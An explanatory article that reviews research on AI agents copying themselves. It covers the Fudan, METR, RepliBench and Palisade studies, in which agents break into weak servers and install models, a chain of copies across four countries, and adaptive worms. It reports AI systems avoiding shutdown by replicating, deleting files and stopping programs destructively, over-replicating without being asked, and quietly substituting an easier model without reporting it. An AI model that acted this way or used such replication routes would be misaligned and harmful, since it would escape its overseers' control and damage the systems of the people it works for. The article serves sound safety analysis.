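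Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests. Its data also end in August 2025. Newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, including many that need several data-centre GPUs. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. In computer security, which matters to an AI that has to break into its destination, the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

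Models that fit on a gaming GPU are a subset of open-weight models, so on the same test they must be at least as far behind the frontier as the best open-weight model. The newer figures therefore set a minimum for the consumer lag in 2026, but no maximum. If the older range still holds, a model on one gaming GPU will be able to do a task in about a year that only frontier models can do today, but today's frontier models will still be too large to move there.

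### Moves that leave the weights behind

An agent can avoid the memory problem by leaving its model where it is. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. Text files in each agent's workspace give it an identity and a memory. One describes its personality, values and communication style, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. Anyone can download the harness, so only these files distinguish one agent from another that uses the same model.

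Such an agent could copy its files to another computer, install the harness there and connect it to the same commercial model. Some AI safety writers call an agent that spreads this way a personality self-replicator. Its files might total 50 kilobytes, while the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B are over two million times larger, and the new computer would not need a GPU. The agent could also keep using a frontier model whose weights it could never obtain. This kind of move is by far the easiest in terms of data and hardware.

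The drawback, as with any agent built on a closed model, is that the provider can stop the copy, in this case by closing its account. But the provider would first have to pick it out from a huge number of legitimate agents that make similar requests. The copy could also switch to a different provider, or to an open-weight model on hardware it had access to. With an open-weight model, it would no longer depend on any provider, but it would again need a suitable machine and would probably be less capable.

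The result may not count as the same AI, because the files leave out the weights, which hold much of a model's character and all of its basic skill. An agent that changes models keeps its name, instructions and memories but may behave quite differently. Pan and colleagues require a replica to have the same functionality, and a copy on a much weaker model would fail that test. In practice, the charity would need the new model to read the note about date formats and finish the seventh year correctly.

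Agents of this kind are also better suited to evolution than models that carry gigabytes of weights, because 50 kilobytes is very easy to send. Random changes would be fatal less often than in von Neumann's machine, since a language model can usually make sense of instructions with a missing sentence or a wrong word. An agent can also rewrite its own instructions on purpose. Useful variations could therefore build up quickly, as long as the copies could keep paying for inference.

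## How capable must a model be when it already has access to the other machine?

Suppose the charity already owns a second server with a suitable GPU, and has given its agent a login there and permission to install software. To copy itself there, the agent has to find its own files, send them across, install any missing software, and start the model and the harness so that the copy answers messages. It doesn't have to break in or pay for anything. Some models from 2024, much weaker than today's best, could copy themselves this way in laboratory tests, and at least one of them was small enough to run on a good home computer.

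### The first tests

Researchers at METR published the first detailed tests in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new problems. They imagined an AI that earns money, buys computing power with it, installs itself on new machines, and changes its approach when a strategy fails. They did not require the AI to get its weights out of its developer's control.

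Researchers built four simple agents and gave them twelve tasks, three of which are directly relevant to an AI copying itself. In one, the agent received an account with a cloud company and had to set up GPT-J, an early open-weight model, on a rented server. Another task was to write a new language-model agent, and the third was to ensure that an agent would start again whenever its machine restarted.

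The agents completed only the easiest of the twelve tasks. They could use a command line, write code for the task and find information on web pages. They also recovered from some mistakes, especially when the error message was informative. But they repeated failed steps, made things up, planned unrealistically and misdiagnosed errors. They also had a poor understanding of what they were, which is a serious handicap for an AI that has to copy itself.

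Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests could not rule out replication by agents in the near future, and later models are much more capable than the ones they tested. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best models of late 2023 almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour or more. By mid-2025, the best models completed over 40% of them. The agents that Air and colleagues tested in 2026 could install a 122-billion-parameter model, about twenty times the size of GPT-J, on a machine they had just broken into.

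### Two studies at Fudan University

The first success at the whole task came a year after METR's paper. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. A harness let each model type commands and read the results. Before every action, it made the model write down how it understood the situation, what was missing, what it had learned and its next three steps. The researchers told each model in one sentence to replicate itself, then left it alone.

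Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. Neither model ever refused, so these rates measure their ability. A successful run could take more than 30 steps.

But in all twenty trials the copy stayed on the original machine, because the instruction was to start a second running instance on the same device. The researchers had first used two computers on a local network, and an AI also copied itself from one to the other and ran independently. They then moved to a single isolated server for safety, and they give no success rate for the two-computer runs.

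The failures show that the difficult part was getting the copy's model running. In three of its trials, Llama never worked out what a working copy of itself required, including that it had to start a second model as well as a second harness. In some of these runs it kept working on a copy that didn't respond, and in others it started a dummy program and treated that as the copy's model. In another failed run, an AI couldn't start the new model and suspected a conflict with a program that was already running. It shut down that program, which was its own model, and this ended the run.

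Pan and colleagues also asked the AI to tell its copy to replicate too, and both models produced a chain of copies at least once. In another test, they planted code that told the AI to replicate whenever somebody tried to shut it down, and it copied itself before the original stopped. The researchers supplied the idea of avoiding shutdown, so the second result is evidence only of ability.

In March 2025, Pan and colleagues published a larger study that gave 32 models ten trials each. This time the copy had to run in a second container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves much like a separate computer. Both containers were on the same physical server and used the same type of GPU, so the AI did not have to adapt to different hardware.

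The AI received credentials for requesting the second container, a command line, and a folder with its own weights and code, including the scripts that start the model. It was not given a procedure. The researchers had removed some entries from the folder's list of required software, so an AI that only followed the list would hit errors. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes, mainly because larger files take longer to transfer. At the end, a tester greeted the copy to see whether it replied.

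According to the paper's abstract and main results, 11 of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The discussion section gives the number as nine, without explaining the difference. The table shows some results from both studies. Its last column is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates consistent with each result.

| Model | Parameters | Study | Successes in ten trials | 95% confidence interval |
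|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 73 billion | 2024, same machine | 9 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71 billion | 2024, same machine | 5 | 19% to 81% |
| Mistral Large | 123 billion | 2025, second container | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33 billion | 2025, second container | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15 billion | 2025, second container | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 2025, second container | 0 | 0% to 31% |

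The intervals are so wide that ten trials can't reliably rank two models or prove that a model is unable to do the task. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all ten about 35% of the time, so some of the 21 systems with no successes may be able to do it.

The pattern across all 32 systems is better evidence. Pan and colleagues compared each model's success rate with its average score on LiveBench, a public test of general ability. The correlation was 0.69, so differences in general ability account for about half the variation in success. No model with an average score below about 39 succeeded. Of the six skills that LiveBench measures, language and coding correlated most closely with success. This makes sense because the AI spends most of its time writing commands and reading their output.

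A model's general ability is a better guide to how well it will do than its size. Qwen2.5 32B did as well as Mistral Large, which is nearly four times as big. Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B and came out less than five months later, but on average it got 32% further through the study's milestones and needed 18% fewer steps to succeed.

### Why stronger models had failed earlier tests

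These results seem to contradict those of OpenAI and Google, which had tested stronger models on related tasks and reported that the models mostly failed. Pan and colleagues think the companies' tests didn't bring out everything the models could do, and complain that the companies published too little about their harnesses for anyone to check.

A harness can make a large difference. On SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, AISI found that the best harnesses of late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with a minimal one. But Pan and colleagues say they changed only the planning part of the usual design, so the harness may not fully explain their results.

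The tasks were also different. OpenAI asked its models to set up Mistral 7B, another company's model, and in some of the runs that appeared to pass, the AI had used an easier model without reporting it. In the Fudan tests, the AI was copying itself, so it already had a working example on its own disk, including the start-up scripts. It's usually much easier to get a program running when you can look at one that already runs. Copying itself may therefore have been easier for an AI than installing an unfamiliar model.

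### Could a script have done it?

The AI copied a folder and started two programs. Engineers write scripts to do that every day, so anyone who has managed servers would probably find it unremarkable. Pan and colleagues argue that replication "is not a simple copy-and-paste", because the AI had to make a plan, deal with faults and leave behind a service that could take instructions.

The study contains good evidence for the objection. In about 90% of cases, the systems transferred the whole folder with a single command. The procedure the researchers wrote for human readers has only five steps. A script with those steps and a complete list of the required software would probably have passed every trial, which none of the models in the table did. The script's writer would have anticipated the target, so copying to it would require no intelligence.

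But the AI didn't have such a script. In one successful run, which took 32 steps, Qwen2.5 72B began with a vague three-part plan: get permission, start the container, replicate. By the fifteenth step, its plan was to start the model with "the correct script", and after two more rounds of searching, it had identified that script. In another run, Mistral Large could not start its model because the machine couldn't find the necessary program. It corrected the setting responsible, guessed the location of a file, read the file to see why the guess was wrong, and then searched the disk until it found the right one.

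Pan and colleagues reviewed the runs by hand and recorded how often each model overcame an obstacle. Llama 3.3 70B overcame about 90% of obstacles. Mistral Large overcame about twice the share that Mistral Nemo did, which never completed the task.

Copying needs no ability when somebody has prepared for it, but these systems had to do most of the preparation themselves. The tests measure whether a model can do a fairly easy job at the level of a junior systems administrator.

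The strongest evidence that a model could do more than a simple script comes from three further tests with Qwen2.5 72B. In one, the researchers removed essential software from the target; in another, other programs were using the network connections that the copy needed; and in the last, the disk was too small. The researchers describe successful replications under all three conditions but give no success rates.

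It sometimes solved problems destructively, by stopping programs that were in its way and deleting files on the target to make room. If the charity's second server held the only copy of its old donation records, an agent that behaved like this could delete them while replicating itself, and so ruin the job it was supposed to do.

Repeating the study today would give weaker evidence of problem-solving, because Pan and colleagues published their harness design and five-step procedure, and both may be in the training data of newer models.

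### Passing the parts and passing the whole

RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of component tasks, covers much more than the Fudan tests. Its four parts are obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and staying there. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. The charity's agent could skip both because it already has a server to move to.

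Models have improved quickly at these tasks. AISI tracks 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations over time. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The top models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but still struggled to copy an AI onto the new machine and to keep their access to it.

The leading models of 2025 had trouble with a stage that much weaker models had completed at Fudan, probably because the two groups set tasks of different difficulty under similar names. An exact comparison is impossible because AISI doesn't disclose the details of its high-risk tasks. *SOCK* (2025) proposes a benchmark for replication and persistence to address what it describes as the lack of a standard end-to-end test.

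An average over the stages can also hide a weak one. Suppose a model scores 90% on two stages, 50% on a third and 10% on a fourth. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, it will get through all four only about 4% of the time. A model that scores 60% on every stage has the same average but about a 13% chance of getting through all four.

Separate tests are also easier than a complete run, because mistakes in one test don't carry over to the next. Llama, for example, might have passed a later test that supplied a properly installed model, but in the complete run its dummy program left it with nothing that worked to build on. AISI adds that an AI in the real world would have to complete the sequence without anyone noticing. In December 2025 it considered current models unlikely to succeed under those conditions.

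Tests can also underestimate a model by stopping it too early. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that evaluations usually limit how much computing an agent can use, and that raising the limit changes which tasks it can solve. The smaller models at Fudan had 40 minutes. Some of them might have succeeded with a whole night, though more time would not help a model that keeps repeating the same mistake.

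### When copying takes a single command

Companies that run large online services often use cluster software, which manages programs across many machines and starts more copies of any of them on request. An agent in such a system has to do very little of the copying itself, so researchers can test whether it recognises when it needs a copy and where the copy should go.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 21 models and model settings, mostly from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster and had to keep that service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. The process would also remove any copies added to the same group, so to stay available in the long run, the agent had to set up a new group that the process didn't control.

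Eighteen of the 21 models started an extra copy in at least one of their ten trials. Only seven models ever set up a separate group. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in seven of its ten trials.

Qwen2.5 72B, which had replicated in nine of ten trials at Fudan, added copies in eight trials here but never set up a separate group. In one run it raised the number of copies to nine and, when the number fell, raised it to nine again. Other models set up a new group successfully but didn't detect that they had finished. One kept checking the old group and, because that group was still shrinking, created another new one.

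These agents were bad at recognising that a strategy had failed and trying a different one, which Kinniment and colleagues had listed last. An AI acting without instructions would need that skill constantly. A model can therefore be good at copying itself on request but poor at deciding when a copy would help.

The comparison is imperfect because nobody told these agents to copy themselves. A score of zero may mean that a model could have set up a separate group but didn't consider it appropriate. The closed models also didn't fully replicate, since each "copy" was only another harness connected to the same model.

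In earlier work from the same laboratory, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of 21 models had a marked tendency to make too many copies without being asked. In one scenario, where the agent had to bring an overloaded service back to normal, Qwen2.5 72B started more copies than it needed in every trial, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did. When the service itself was under threat, Claude Sonnet 4 started too many in nine trials out of ten.

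This is weaker evidence of a drive to replicate than it may sound, because adding copies is the normal way to relieve an overloaded service and the agents had instructions to keep theirs running. Zhang and colleagues also report that a threat of shutdown made OpenAI's o4-mini more likely to replicate against its instructions, but the increase was from two trials in ten to three. As of its December 2025 report, AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

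### How low is the minimum?

When researchers at Fudan gave models access to a similar machine and their own files, but no procedure for copying themselves, the least capable model they saw succeed was Qwen2.5 14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024. It succeeded in three of ten trials. Pan and colleagues also mention a 10% success rate for an unnamed model of about that size. They date the earliest model with this ability to June 2024.

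The minimum is probably lower. A different harness or a longer time limit might have helped some of the smaller models, and newer models can do more with the same number of parameters, as the two versions of Llama show. The nine-billion-parameter model that Zhou and Freeman studied in 2026 got inference running on most of the hardware they tried. This is only one stage of replication, but Llama 3.1 failed at it in several trials.

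A model at this level of ability would need very little hardware. With four-bit weights, at Epoch AI's average of 0.54 bytes per parameter, Qwen2.5 14B would take up about 8 GB and fit on many gaming GPUs. Quantisation might make the model less capable, though, and it succeeds only 30% of the time to begin with.

How much a 30% success rate matters depends on what happens after a failure. If the AI could start again, and each attempt were independent, it would succeed at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time. The Fudan researchers restored everything to its original state between trials, but the charity's agent would have to clean up after itself, and it couldn't try again if it had shut down its own model. It would also need to know that it had failed, and an AI that mistakes a dummy program for a working copy doesn't know that. More capable models are better at finding and correcting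 their own errors, an advantage that a count of first successes doesn't capture.

An agent built on a closed model such as Claude or GPT would fail the Fudan test without access to its own weights, however capable it was.

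## What changes when the AI must also get into the other machine?

In every Fudan test, the AI already had permission to use the place it copied itself to. If the charity owned only one server, its agent would have to rent another, which takes money and an account, or break into somebody else's. As far as Air and colleagues know, their Palisade study of May 2026 was the first to test breaking in and copying as one continuous task. The study's targets were so poorly secured that even the older Claude and GPT models nearly always got in. Those models mostly failed afterwards, when they had to get an AI running on the machine they had taken over.

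### Weak targets and an explicit instruction

In most runs, the researchers used two containers on one GPU server, joined by a private network. The agent worked in one container. The other ran a small program the researchers had written, with one security flaw and no defences around it. They told the agent which machine to attack and instructed it to take full control, meaning the right to run any program and change any file, and to set up a working AI there. The agent had to find the flaw itself, without help once it had started.

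A run counted as a success when the copied model answered a request. In total, the researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments with 22 versions of the instructions. The versions differed in how they described the exercise and how much they revealed about what to copy.

Of the ten models tested, the four Qwen models had to copy themselves, while the three Claude and three GPT models had to install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In the news article *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore wrote that the successful models copied their own weights, which is true only of the Qwen models. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, described both kinds of test correctly. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is therefore how often it installed a different AI, which did far worse on the same test.

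The Qwen agents also worked in pairs, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and a break-in uses up much of that limit. The agent that broke in then started a second agent, with a blank record, to do the copying. Claude and GPT could take in enough text to do both jobs in one session.

### The results

The table shows how many runs reached each stage. It leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

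| Model | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control | Transferred the weights | Started the model | Copy replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 (33%) |
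| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 (33%) |

Claude's improvement is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval is 8% to 31% for Opus 4.5 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about three months later. The two best Qwen models are much harder to rank because the intervals around their scores of 19% and 33% overlap.

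Some of these success rates would be much lower if refusals counted as failures. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its rate would fall from 33% to 15%. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused even more often, in 77 of 124 runs. Opus 4.6 refused in only four of 40 runs, and its rate would still be above 70%.

Leaving refusals out is the right choice for measuring difficulty, but the runs that remain may not be typical. If a model mostly accepted versions of the instructions that also gave more help, its success rate would look too high. This can't have affected Opus 4, which never refused.

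The refusals were also erratic. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of runs against one target, none of 114 against another, and 78% in the last round of tests. Air and colleagues suspect that the name of one test program triggered refusals. They add that anyone with an open-weight model's files can train it not to refuse, so a high refusal rate doesn't mean such a model can't spread.

### Getting in was the easy part

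Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, and in 35 of them it found the Qwen files it was supposed to copy. It transferred the weights in only eight runs and ended with a working copy in two.

In both the Opus and GPT families, all of the measured improvement between older and newer models came after the break-in. Opus 4.6 was no better than Opus 4 at taking control, which it did in 35 of 36 runs. Once it had control, it produced a working copy 83% of the time, compared with 6% for Opus 4. GPT-5 took control in 96% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 94%, while the success rate after taking control rose from 0% to 35%.

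Opus 4 already had a perfect score on the hacking part of the test, so the test could not show whether newer models are better at it. Harder targets might have shown a large difference.

As the Claude models improved, they failed later in the process. Opus 4 mostly failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them and started the model, but in 20 of the 26 runs where it did both, the model never replied. Opus 4.6 completed every stage in most runs. GPT-5 transferred the weights 20 times but never started the model.

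The Qwen models failed at other steps. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took control in 30 runs but started its second agent in only 15. It transferred its weights in nine of those, and all nine copies worked. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B nearly always started its second agent and transferred the weights, but in 11 of 27 runs it couldn't start the copied model.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never located its own files after taking control of the other machine. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the same number of parameters, made four working copies of itself. Two versions of Llama differed in a similar way in the Fudan tests.

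### Why was installing an AI so hard?

These results seem surprising given the Fudan ones, in which Qwen2.5 32B, a much weaker model than Claude Opus 4, copied itself in seven of ten trials.

One likely reason is that each Fudan agent could copy its own working installation. The Claude and GPT agents in the Palisade tests ran on their developers' servers. The machine they worked from stored Qwen's files and settings but did not need to run the model. They had to install inference software on the target and get an unfamiliar model to work with it.

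*InferenceBench* (2026), which tests how well agents can set up and speed up AI models, offers some support for this explanation. In the main version, agents receive a model and suitable hardware but no working server (here, the program that runs the model and answers requests), and they sometimes fail to produce one. These failures became less common when agents started with a working server. Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to the best model in the Palisade tests, benefited because it could avoid several early mistakes.

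Air and colleagues give a different explanation for the Qwen models. They write that failures after the second agent had started usually came from running out of room for text or from transfers that took too long, "rather than capability limits". Better harnesses and longer time limits would probably help. But it would be a mistake to attribute all of these failures to the harness, because an engineer who has to move 119 GB of files expects it to take a while and keeps notes, and an agent that doesn't do this lacks a skill the job requires.

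Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 got the same score on different tasks, which is little evidence of which model is more capable. Air and colleagues note that Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single GPU, already matches GPT-5.4 at 33%. But GPT-5.4 had to install a model with more than four times as many parameters, and it did the whole job in one session. GPT-5.4 was much better at getting in, with 94% against 58%, while Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often at its easier installation.

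### A chain of copies

A copy that answers one request might still be unable to make another copy. To test this, the researchers saved the machine exactly as a successful Qwen3.5-122B-A10B agent had left it, then used it as the starting point for an attack on a new target. They repeated this with a copy of the copy.

The success rate fell from 19% for the original to 9% for the first copy and 6% for the next. The copies took control of the target in about 95% of runs but often failed in the last stages. Once the weights had reached the target, the original produced a working model in 9 of 9 runs, the first copy in 10 of 22, and the next copy in 6 of 16.

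The weights were the same each time, so the model had not become less able. The targets were different, which may explain part of the drop. Each copy may also have inherited an installation that an agent had put together, including any shortcuts and oddities. Such an installation might run a model well enough but be awkward to reproduce. If so, small faults could build up along a chain, as happened with the corrupted copy in the Xerox worm.

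At these rates, if a chain started from a single agent and each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would reach a third new machine. The researchers avoided this problem by starting every round from a copy they knew worked.

They then rented four machines from three cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy to the Indian one. Each target had a different security flaw. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, or about 54 minutes each, and no human intervened or restarted anything. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

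If each copy has a 33% chance of succeeding, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. Air and colleagues report this one chain and give no success rate for others like it, so their result proves that such a chain is possible but not that it is likely.

The four machines were also very similar, despite being in different places. All of them ran Ubuntu, a common version of the Linux operating system, and had Nvidia data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory. The researchers had set up each machine so that the next target always appeared under the same name, which let them reuse the instruction word for word. The agent faced a new flaw each time, but the rest of the setup was planned in advance. So the chain is only weak evidence about whether an AI could install itself on an unfamiliar kind of system.

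Palisade found that crossing a border was no harder for the agent than moving within a region, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Distance matters more to whoever has to stop the copies, because shutting them down could require help from authorities in four countries.

### How fast could the copies multiply?

Palisade also published an online simulator that projects the measured success rates and times over a longer period, assuming that every copy keeps attacking and there are always more targets. The Decoder reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve simulated hours. Palisade describes this as an upper limit, because the test machines were weak and the agents knew where to find them.

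A rough calculation shows where such a number comes from. Suppose that each attempt takes 45 minutes, so that there is time for 16 rounds. If 81% of attempts succeed, the number of copies is multiplied by 1.81 in each round, and

1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,000.

But the copies that Opus made in the tests were Qwen models, so their own attacks would succeed at Qwen's rate. At 19%, the same calculation gives 1.19¹⁶, or about 16 copies. At Qwen3.6-27B's rate of 33%, it gives about 100. To reach 13,000, every copy would have to be as capable as Opus 4.6, and so would need weights that Anthropic keeps on its own servers.

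The gap between 16 and 13,000 also shows how much the success rate matters. An open-weight model as good at this task as Opus 4.6 would spread far faster than today's Qwen models, for as long as it could find suitable machines.

### A warning and the objections to it

In a *Guardian* interview that Landymore quotes, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said the world was quickly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". He said such an AI could take its own weights and copy itself to thousands of computers.

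The study supports only part of this. It shows that models can copy themselves without human help and that they got much better at it within a year. But no model in the study had to get its weights out of a developer's control. Air and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model acting on its own initiative would face this extra barrier and would probably need much more hardware.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, told the same newspaper that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". He thought the results might look much less frightening in a real company's network with even moderate monitoring. He agreed that this was probably the first time an AI had broken into a server and copied itself there, but pointed out that malicious software has copied itself between computers for decades. He also thought somebody would notice such large transfers.

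Air and colleagues concede most of the first point in their own list of limits:

- Each target had a single, simple flaw and none of the usual defences.
- A successful break-in gave the agent more access than it normally would on a real system, where an attacker would typically need further steps.
- The agents knew which machine to attack and did not have to search for one.
- Every target had a suitable GPU and enough disk space, which few machines on the internet have.

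The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding a machine that is reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, a step they did not test. On the other hand, they note that the success rates could be higher with more effort, because they did not train any model for the task or tune the harnesses to particular models.

O'Reilly's objection is strong, but it applies mainly to the break-in. Better defences would not make it harder to install a model once an agent had full control, and most of the Claude and GPT failures happened at that stage. If Opus 4.6 could get into only one real machine in twenty, and then succeeded 83% of the time, it would produce a working copy on about 4% of the machines it tried. That is far below 81%, but an agent that could try hundreds of machines would not need a high success rate.

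His comparison with older malicious software is fair about the copying. But the Morris worm could use only the break-in methods Morris had supplied, while these agents had to find each flaw themselves. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who has built AI systems and works at HIM Business School, called the result "a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. He thought the rapid improvement was the new part.

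Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the agents had performed "a sequence of fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". He didn't think a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could feasibly copy itself, because it needs so much hardware. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks. Air and colleagues also take criminal use seriously. A person's help would make the problem easier for the AI, because the person could choose the targets and provide the first machine, as the researchers did here. An AI acting alone would have to do both.

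### Later tests with different tasks

Later studies in 2026 tested related abilities under different conditions. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, published in June, describes a worm that uses an open-weight model to plan its attacks. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 467* (2026), the worm identified a weakness about four times in five and exploited slightly more than half of the weaknesses it identified. After exploiting a weakness, it copied itself in nearly nine cases out of ten. Together, these rates give an overall success rate of about 37%.

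In this study, getting in was harder than copying, the reverse of the result for Claude and GPT in the Palisade tests. The difference probably comes from what the researchers prepared. The worm had ready-made tools for copying itself, so its model had much less to work out at that stage, while Air and colleagues made the break-in easy and left the installation to the agent. Neither study shows that one step is always harder than the other.

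In October, Zhou and Freeman reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. The tests left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

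This is compatible with the Palisade result, which involved different hardware. Qwen3.6-27B is below that size and had already completed the whole sequence in May, but Air and colleagues gave it servers with 80 GB GPUs, on which standard inference software runs with little adjustment. Zhou and Freeman were interested in cheap household devices, which have far less memory and vary much more.

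## Can an AI set itself up on systems it has been told nothing about?

The four machines in Palisade's longest chain had the same operating system and similar GPUs, so a copy that could set itself up on one could do much the same on the next. Devices in homes and on office networks vary far more, and nobody could describe every one to an AI in advance. Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 study for Anthropic tested AIs on more varied machines, as did *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the June study of a worm that plans its own attacks. The AIs needed very little information about particular machines, but they relied heavily on their training and on help from their harnesses, and the model that did the work often stayed where it was.

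### Three kinds of knowledge

Suppose another organisation donates a used server to the charity. The charity gives its agent a login and asks it to set up a copy of itself there, but nobody knows what kind of server it is. The agent could draw on three kinds of knowledge:

- facts about this particular server, such as its operating system, processor and free disk space
- general knowledge of computing, which the model learned in training and holds in its weights
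- guidance from the harness, such as a list of steps, a reference manual or a ready-made tool.

The agent starts with no facts about the server, but it can soon find most of them, because any logged-in user can look up the operating system version, processor type and amount of memory. It needs enough general knowledge to decide what to look up and to understand the results. If the server has an unusual GPU, for example, the agent has to know or find out which inference software supports it. A good manual in the harness could fill some gaps in the model's knowledge.

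An agent can therefore know a lot about a machine it has been told nothing about. Similarly, a mechanic can often repair a car she has never seen, because she knows how engines work and may have the manual. The agent would have a much harder time without a login, since a well-run server reveals very little to anyone who isn't logged in.

The Morris worm had no general knowledge and no facts about individual computers. It could only follow instructions Morris had written beforehand, which correspond to the guidance a harness gives a model. The Fudan researchers gave their agents no procedure, but each agent could examine its own working installation, and the target machine was nearly identical to the one the agent started on. Neither case is good evidence about what a model could do on an unfamiliar kind of machine.

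### Nine types of hardware

Inference software is tied to particular processors, so on an unfamiliar machine the AI is likely to have the most trouble getting a model running. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes this as the stage where ordinary automated programs get stuck. The wrong driver, missing software and too little memory each produce different errors, and a person setting up a model at home can spend hours on them.

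Zhou and Freeman tested this stage separately. They had a nine-billion-parameter model try to get inference running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. According to 华尔街见闻, these included a Mac, a machine with a gaming GPU, and a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer. The model read the error messages and wrote its own scripts to install whatever was missing.

A fixed program would have needed a version for each type of machine, as the Morris worm did. This model made the adjustments itself, which supports Zhou and Freeman's claim that a self-replicating AI, unlike ordinary malicious software, could work out how to use unfamiliar devices.

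But the model did not install itself. According to 华尔街见闻, Qwen3.5-9B installed Llama 3.1 8B. The two are nearly the same size, so most machines that can run one should be able to run the other. Llama was probably easier to install, though, because it came out in 2024 and people have published a lot of advice on running it. A newer model's training data may include much of that advice, but it can't include much about the model itself.

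The eight-out-of-nine result also counts types of hardware, not attempts. In a related test, the first generation of agents built on the same model succeeded only 45% of the time.

### Notes for later copies

That related test examined whether an AI could benefit from its predecessors' experience. When an agent got stuck, the harness started a new one with the old agent's notes, including the errors it had met and the fixes it had tried. 华尔街见闻 reports that the researchers ran six generations of Qwen3.5-9B this way. The first generation got inference running in 45% of cases, and later ones in 61% to 84%. The model's weights stayed the same, so 华尔街见闻 attributes the improvement to the notes.

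Raising an AI's success rate on each machine from 45% to 84% would raise its chance of succeeding on three machines in a row from about 9% to about 59%. In Palisade's chain tests, by contrast, later copies did worse than the original. Those copies inherited a working installation, but Palisade had not designed the tests to pass on lessons from earlier attempts.

华尔街见闻 compares the process to Lamarckian evolution, the discredited theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. An agent can write down what worked, and the next agent can use it immediately instead of waiting for a lucky random change.

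The later agents started with some guidance, but it came from notes that other agents, not a person, had written about earlier machines. Such notes are useful only if the machines have something in common. If the charity's agent had learned how to set up a model on a Mac, its notes might be of little use on the donated server. An agent could also pass on a wrong diagnosis, and later agents might waste time on it.

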